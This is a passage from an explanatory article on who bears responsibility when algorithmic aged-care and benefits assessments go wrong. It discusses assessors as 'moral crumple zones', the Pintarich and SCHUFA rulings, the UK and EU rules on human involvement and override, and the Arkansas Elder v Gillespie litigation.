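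Compulsory sign-off gives the reviewer power but little information. A careful reviewer might notice the diagnosis and phone Arthur's wife, but one with a few minutes for each file would see consistent answers and sign. That reviewer would then be formally responsible for an error they had no practical way of recognising, and whoever set the workload should share the blame.

### What the department says about assessors

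When the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing told assessment organisations about the ban, it also said in its talking points that assessors "play a critical role" by using their clinical judgement to complete the IAT. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, repeated much of this in Parliament, saying that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input" and that it relied on assessors "documenting their advice" first (HelloCare, *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn't replace assessors*, 2026). A department spokesperson used almost the same words in response to a Guardian story.

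The Medical Republic took this to mean that any wrong result is the assessor's fault. The department did not say so, and it had not replied by the publication's deadline when asked whether it meant that. The department's statement is partly true, since Arthur's level does depend on how the nurse scores him. But "advice" is a misleading word for the scores the IAT uses, because the nurse's actual advice, that Arthur needs level 5, does not affect his level.

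HelloCare also quoted an anonymous assessor and delegate from an online forum, who said that some assessors recorded inaccurate information and that this affected results. The poster thought assessors were not to blame, and complained that training in May had promised them the option to override. An anonymous post is weak evidence of how often such errors occur, but it suggests that someone can see them every day and still think the lack of power to correct a result is the more serious problem.

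If results depend on assessors' answers, they also depend on the department, which writes the questions, sets the training and contracts the organisations that employ the assessors. An assessor who has 90 minutes for a visit and no guidance on fluctuating conditions will probably score what she sees that day. The department would be accountable for the time limit and the lack of guidance even if every wrong result began with an assessor's wrong answer.

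### Is the assessor a moral crumple zone?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator protects the technology and its makers from blame. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Much of the attention fell on the pilots' mistakes, though automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

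Elish's idea fits the assessor's role under the ban fairly well. The nurse can't choose the level, her scoring is the easiest step to criticise, and criticising it draws attention away from the bands and weights. But she has more control than the idea implies, because she decides how to score Arthur.

The idea fits less well with who has been blamed. The Ombudsman criticised the department, and senators and advocates have mostly attacked the algorithm and the government. Similarly, in Arkansas, Bob Taylor, who sued alongside Elder, said the cuts were not necessarily the fault of front-line nurses and blamed "the people who made that policy" (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements*, 2023). When thousands of people have the same complaint, the public can direct its anger at those in charge. An assessor is more exposed to blame when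 one person complains about one visit and nobody is looking at the other cases.

Insurers' clinical reviewers come closer to Elish's description in one respect, because some US laws require a clinician to make each refusal, which lets the insurer attribute a wrong refusal to a named doctor. Yet the families in the Lokken case sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth, not the doctors, so a doctor's signature may keep the software from being scrutinized without preventing a lawsuit against the company.

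Officials can also shift blame to an algorithm by attributing a decision to it, which Davy calls "agency laundering". A crumple zone shifts blame from the algorithm to a person. Both can happen in Arthur's case if the nurse tells his wife that level 3 came from the computer and the department tells a journalist that the computer's result depended on the nurse.

### Can there be a decision if nobody decided?

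An Australian tax case concerned whether a computer-generated letter counts as a decision. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, including some A$335,000 in interest, and asked the tax office to cancel the interest. In December 2014 an officer typed details into a template, and the system sent a letter that the officer had not read. The letter said the office would accept A$839,115.43 if he paid by 30 January. Pintarich borrowed from his bank, paid on time and later learned that the office still wanted most of the interest.

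In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three Federal Court of Australia judges thought the letter naturally meant that the payment would settle Pintarich's whole debt, but he lost by two to one. The majority held that a decision to cancel interest needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, so Pintarich had no decision to rely on. The Tax Institute (2018) reported that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal.

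Justice Kerr dissented. He thought that whether a decision had been made should depend on whether the agency was acting within its normal practices and on how outsiders would understand what it did. Otherwise, an official could disown a letter by saying he had meant something else. The majority replied that such cases would be rare, since the letter came from an unusual mix of typing and templates. Kerr doubted this because agencies were automating more of their work, and his view looks stronger now than it did in 2018. *Deliberation and automation*, a journal article about the case, also argues for a flexible, modern reading of the word "decision".

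*Pintarich* probably wouldn't help Arthur. His delegate reads the scores, concludes that the law requires level 3 and approves it. That is a mental process, even though only one outcome was lawful. *Pintarich* would matter more if delegates approved results in bulk without looking at them, or if the system sent someone a letter stating too high a level and the department wanted to withdraw it. The majority also accepted that its test might not suit every legal question.

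Parliament can avoid the problem by stating who is responsible for an automated result. Kerr's example is a 2011 law on business names that treats a computer program's decision as the agency's own. A similar rule for aged care would stop the department from disowning a result, but it wouldn't give anyone the power to correct one.

### When the score is the decision

European law gives more weight to how much a result influences what happens next. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan, argued that it only produced scores and that the banks made the decisions.

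The EU's highest court, the CJEU, rejected this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about a woman who could not get a loan. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make a contract with someone. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the judges relied on the German court's description of how heavily lenders depended on a low score. The lawyer Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency, and not just the lender, therefore has to comply with Article 22.

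On that reasoning, a company that calculates scores for an agency or insurer can't always avoid responsibility by leaving the last step to its customer. It is less clear whether this applies to a company that only sells software, because SCHUFA ran the calculations itself and held people's data. The ruling also may not cover a tool like the IAT, since a nurse's judgement goes into every answer. Article 22 allows automated decisions that are authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, so a European government could keep a binding formula for care funding if it passed such a law.

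### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

The UK has rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The new rules have applied in full since 5 February 2026.

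The ICO, the data protection regulator, asks in *Meaningful human involvement* whether a person can influence the decision before it takes effect. That person needs the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Arthur's delegate would fail this test because she lacked discretion, however carefully she read the file. The panel that set Rafaela Savva's budget in Kensington would pass. A doctor who signs each refusal in 1.2 seconds may have authority and competence but has no time to use them.

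Failing the test doesn't make a decision unlawful, but it brings extra duties. An agency that uses health data needs the person's explicit consent, or a legal basis that includes a substantial public interest. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act doesn't explicitly require that the person who intervenes be able to change the result, though the right to contest a decision would be worth little without that power.

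Many organisations may be misjudging the role their own systems play in decisions. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the ICO found that employers often described recruitment tools as supporting human decisions when the tools were in practice making them. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

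The test may still change, because ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that define which kinds of involvement count. The ICO published draft guidance in March 2026, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) report still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming in mid-November. Until the final version appears, it will be hard to say how the rules treat a fixed scoring table that only adds up a professional's ratings.

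### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility more explicitly. It classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw those benefits and services. The company or agency that develops such a system must manage its risks, document it and design it so that people can oversee it. The public body that uses it must assess its effects on people's fundamental rights beforehand and assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority. A person who receives a significant adverse decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

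The Act is unusually specific in requiring that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard or reverse its output in a particular case. A ban on overrides like Australia's would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. But the Act covers only AI, and its preamble excludes systems that carry out rules written entirely by people. Germany's table of points would almost certainly fall outside it. The IAT would be a closer case, because its compounding factors use regression equations. Whether a tool counts as AI makes little difference to Arthur, but in Europe it could determine whether anyone must be able to overrule the tool.

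These duties are not yet in force. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The original text gives public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply, so some people will wait much longer for the protection.

### Can officials be personally liable?

Elder's case shows that more than one person can handle a single result. In 2019 Arkansas began using a new assessment tool for its home care programme. A nurse employed by the contractor Optum asked the questions, an algorithm sorted people into tiers, and a nurse from the state's Department of Human Services sent the notice. Elder lost all her care, while Taylor and Jacquelyn Dearmore lost about 30% of their hours.

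All three appealed and asked to keep their care until a hearing, as the law allowed. The department cut it anyway, and they went without for two to three months. The department called this a mistake. The plaintiffs said that its computers were programmed to apply cuts within ten days whether or not someone had appealed, and that the same thing had happened to at least 30 other people. Legal Aid of Arkansas says it had warned the department at least 18 times between 2016 and 2019.

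States are usually immune from claims for damages in federal court, so the plaintiffs also sued senior officials as individuals, including the department's director, Cindy Gillespie, and its chief counsel. Officials have a narrower protection called qualified immunity. They lose it if they violate a clearly established right that a reasonable person would have known about.

In *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), three Eighth Circuit judges let the claims against the officials go ahead. They explained that supervisors can be liable for helping to create, apply or interpret a policy that violates people's rights, or for failing to train and supervise staff properly, but not just because their staff broke the law. The plaintiffs had alleged that each official knew about the problem, failed to fix it and had a part in the new process.

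The judges also held that people had a clearly established right to adequate notice of a cut. According to the docket for *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*, they relied partly on a 2016 ruling against the same department, in which another participant won her claims about notices but lost a claim about the lack of clear standards. An early ruling can therefore make it easier to sue officials later, because they can no longer say the law was unclear.

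The court decided only that the written allegations were enough for the case to continue, and it said the officials might still show later that they were immune. Legal Aid's statement that the plaintiffs "overcame" the officials' immunity therefore goes further than the judgment. No court found any of the officials liable.

The case settled in 2023 for $460,000, with $120,000 for each plaintiff and the rest for legal costs. The threat of holding officials personally liable gave the plaintiffs bargaining power. However, the state paid the settlement, according to Albarado (2023) in *Disabled Arkansans obtain settlement, program improvements in lawsuit against DHS officials*.

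The settlement may have done more for the programme's roughly 11,000 other participants. They now have 35 days to appeal instead of 30, and their care continues automatically if they appeal in time, unless they opt out, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023).

*Elder* concerned cuts made during appeals and poorly explained notices, where earlier rulings had made the law fairly clear. It would be much less useful for challenging a badly weighted formula. No court has set a maximum error rate for a funding tool, so an official who approves a poor tool could usually argue that doing so violated no clearly established right.

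Suing the state instead is also difficult. In August 2025 the same appeals court upheld the dismissal of a woman's claim against Nebraska officials over a notice that ended her Medicaid coverage. It held that she had not alleged an ongoing violation, according to ElderLawAnswers' *State Medicaid Officials Immune from Federal Claim*. Elder could point to yearly reassessments that might cause the same harm again, but someone who loses benefits only once may have no such argument.

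### What a clinician can do about an unsafe result

A nurse remains bound by her profession's rules even when she can't choose the funding level. The Nursing and Midwifery Board of Australia's code of conduct expects nurses to keep accurate records and to document and report concerns about people's safety. In the UK, the Nursing and Midwifery Council's code requires much the same. Under these duties, a nurse who thinks level 3 would leave Arthur unsafe should say so, but she shouldn't invent worse answers to get him more money. She isn't required to secure level 5 for him, since she has no power to do so.

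Refusing to finalise the assessment would rarely help, because Arthur would have no level and someone else would probably repeat the visit. The nurse can do more by putting her disagreement in writing, telling his wife about the 28-day limit for a review and arranging urgent help from other services if he is in danger now.

An internal reviewer will find nothing to correct in a written dissent that reads only "level 3 is too low". If she writes "assessed on a good day; wife reports that he can't wash or dress safely on four days in seven", the reviewer has a reason to question the functional score. That note could raise Arthur's level, though someone may also ask why she didn't score him differently herself. She should write it before she finalises the form, while she can still change the answers.

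A dissent also records what she knew and whom she told. If Arthur is badly hurt in a fall while making breakfast, the dissent could protect her in a disciplinary case. It could also become a substitute for action if assessors attach the same paragraph to every file and nobody reads it. An agency that wanted to learn from dissents would ask assessors to name the specific need that the level doesn't cover, send a copy to someone outside the assessment organisation and reply by a fixed date.

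Dissents become much more powerful when someone collects them. One note in Arthur's file is little evidence of how the tool assesses people with dementia. If 50 nurses sent the department similar notes about fluctuating conditions, officials would find it difficult to claim later that they hadn't known. In Arkansas, the department did not fix the problem despite repeated warnings, but those warnings supported the plaintiffs' claim that senior officials had known about it for years.
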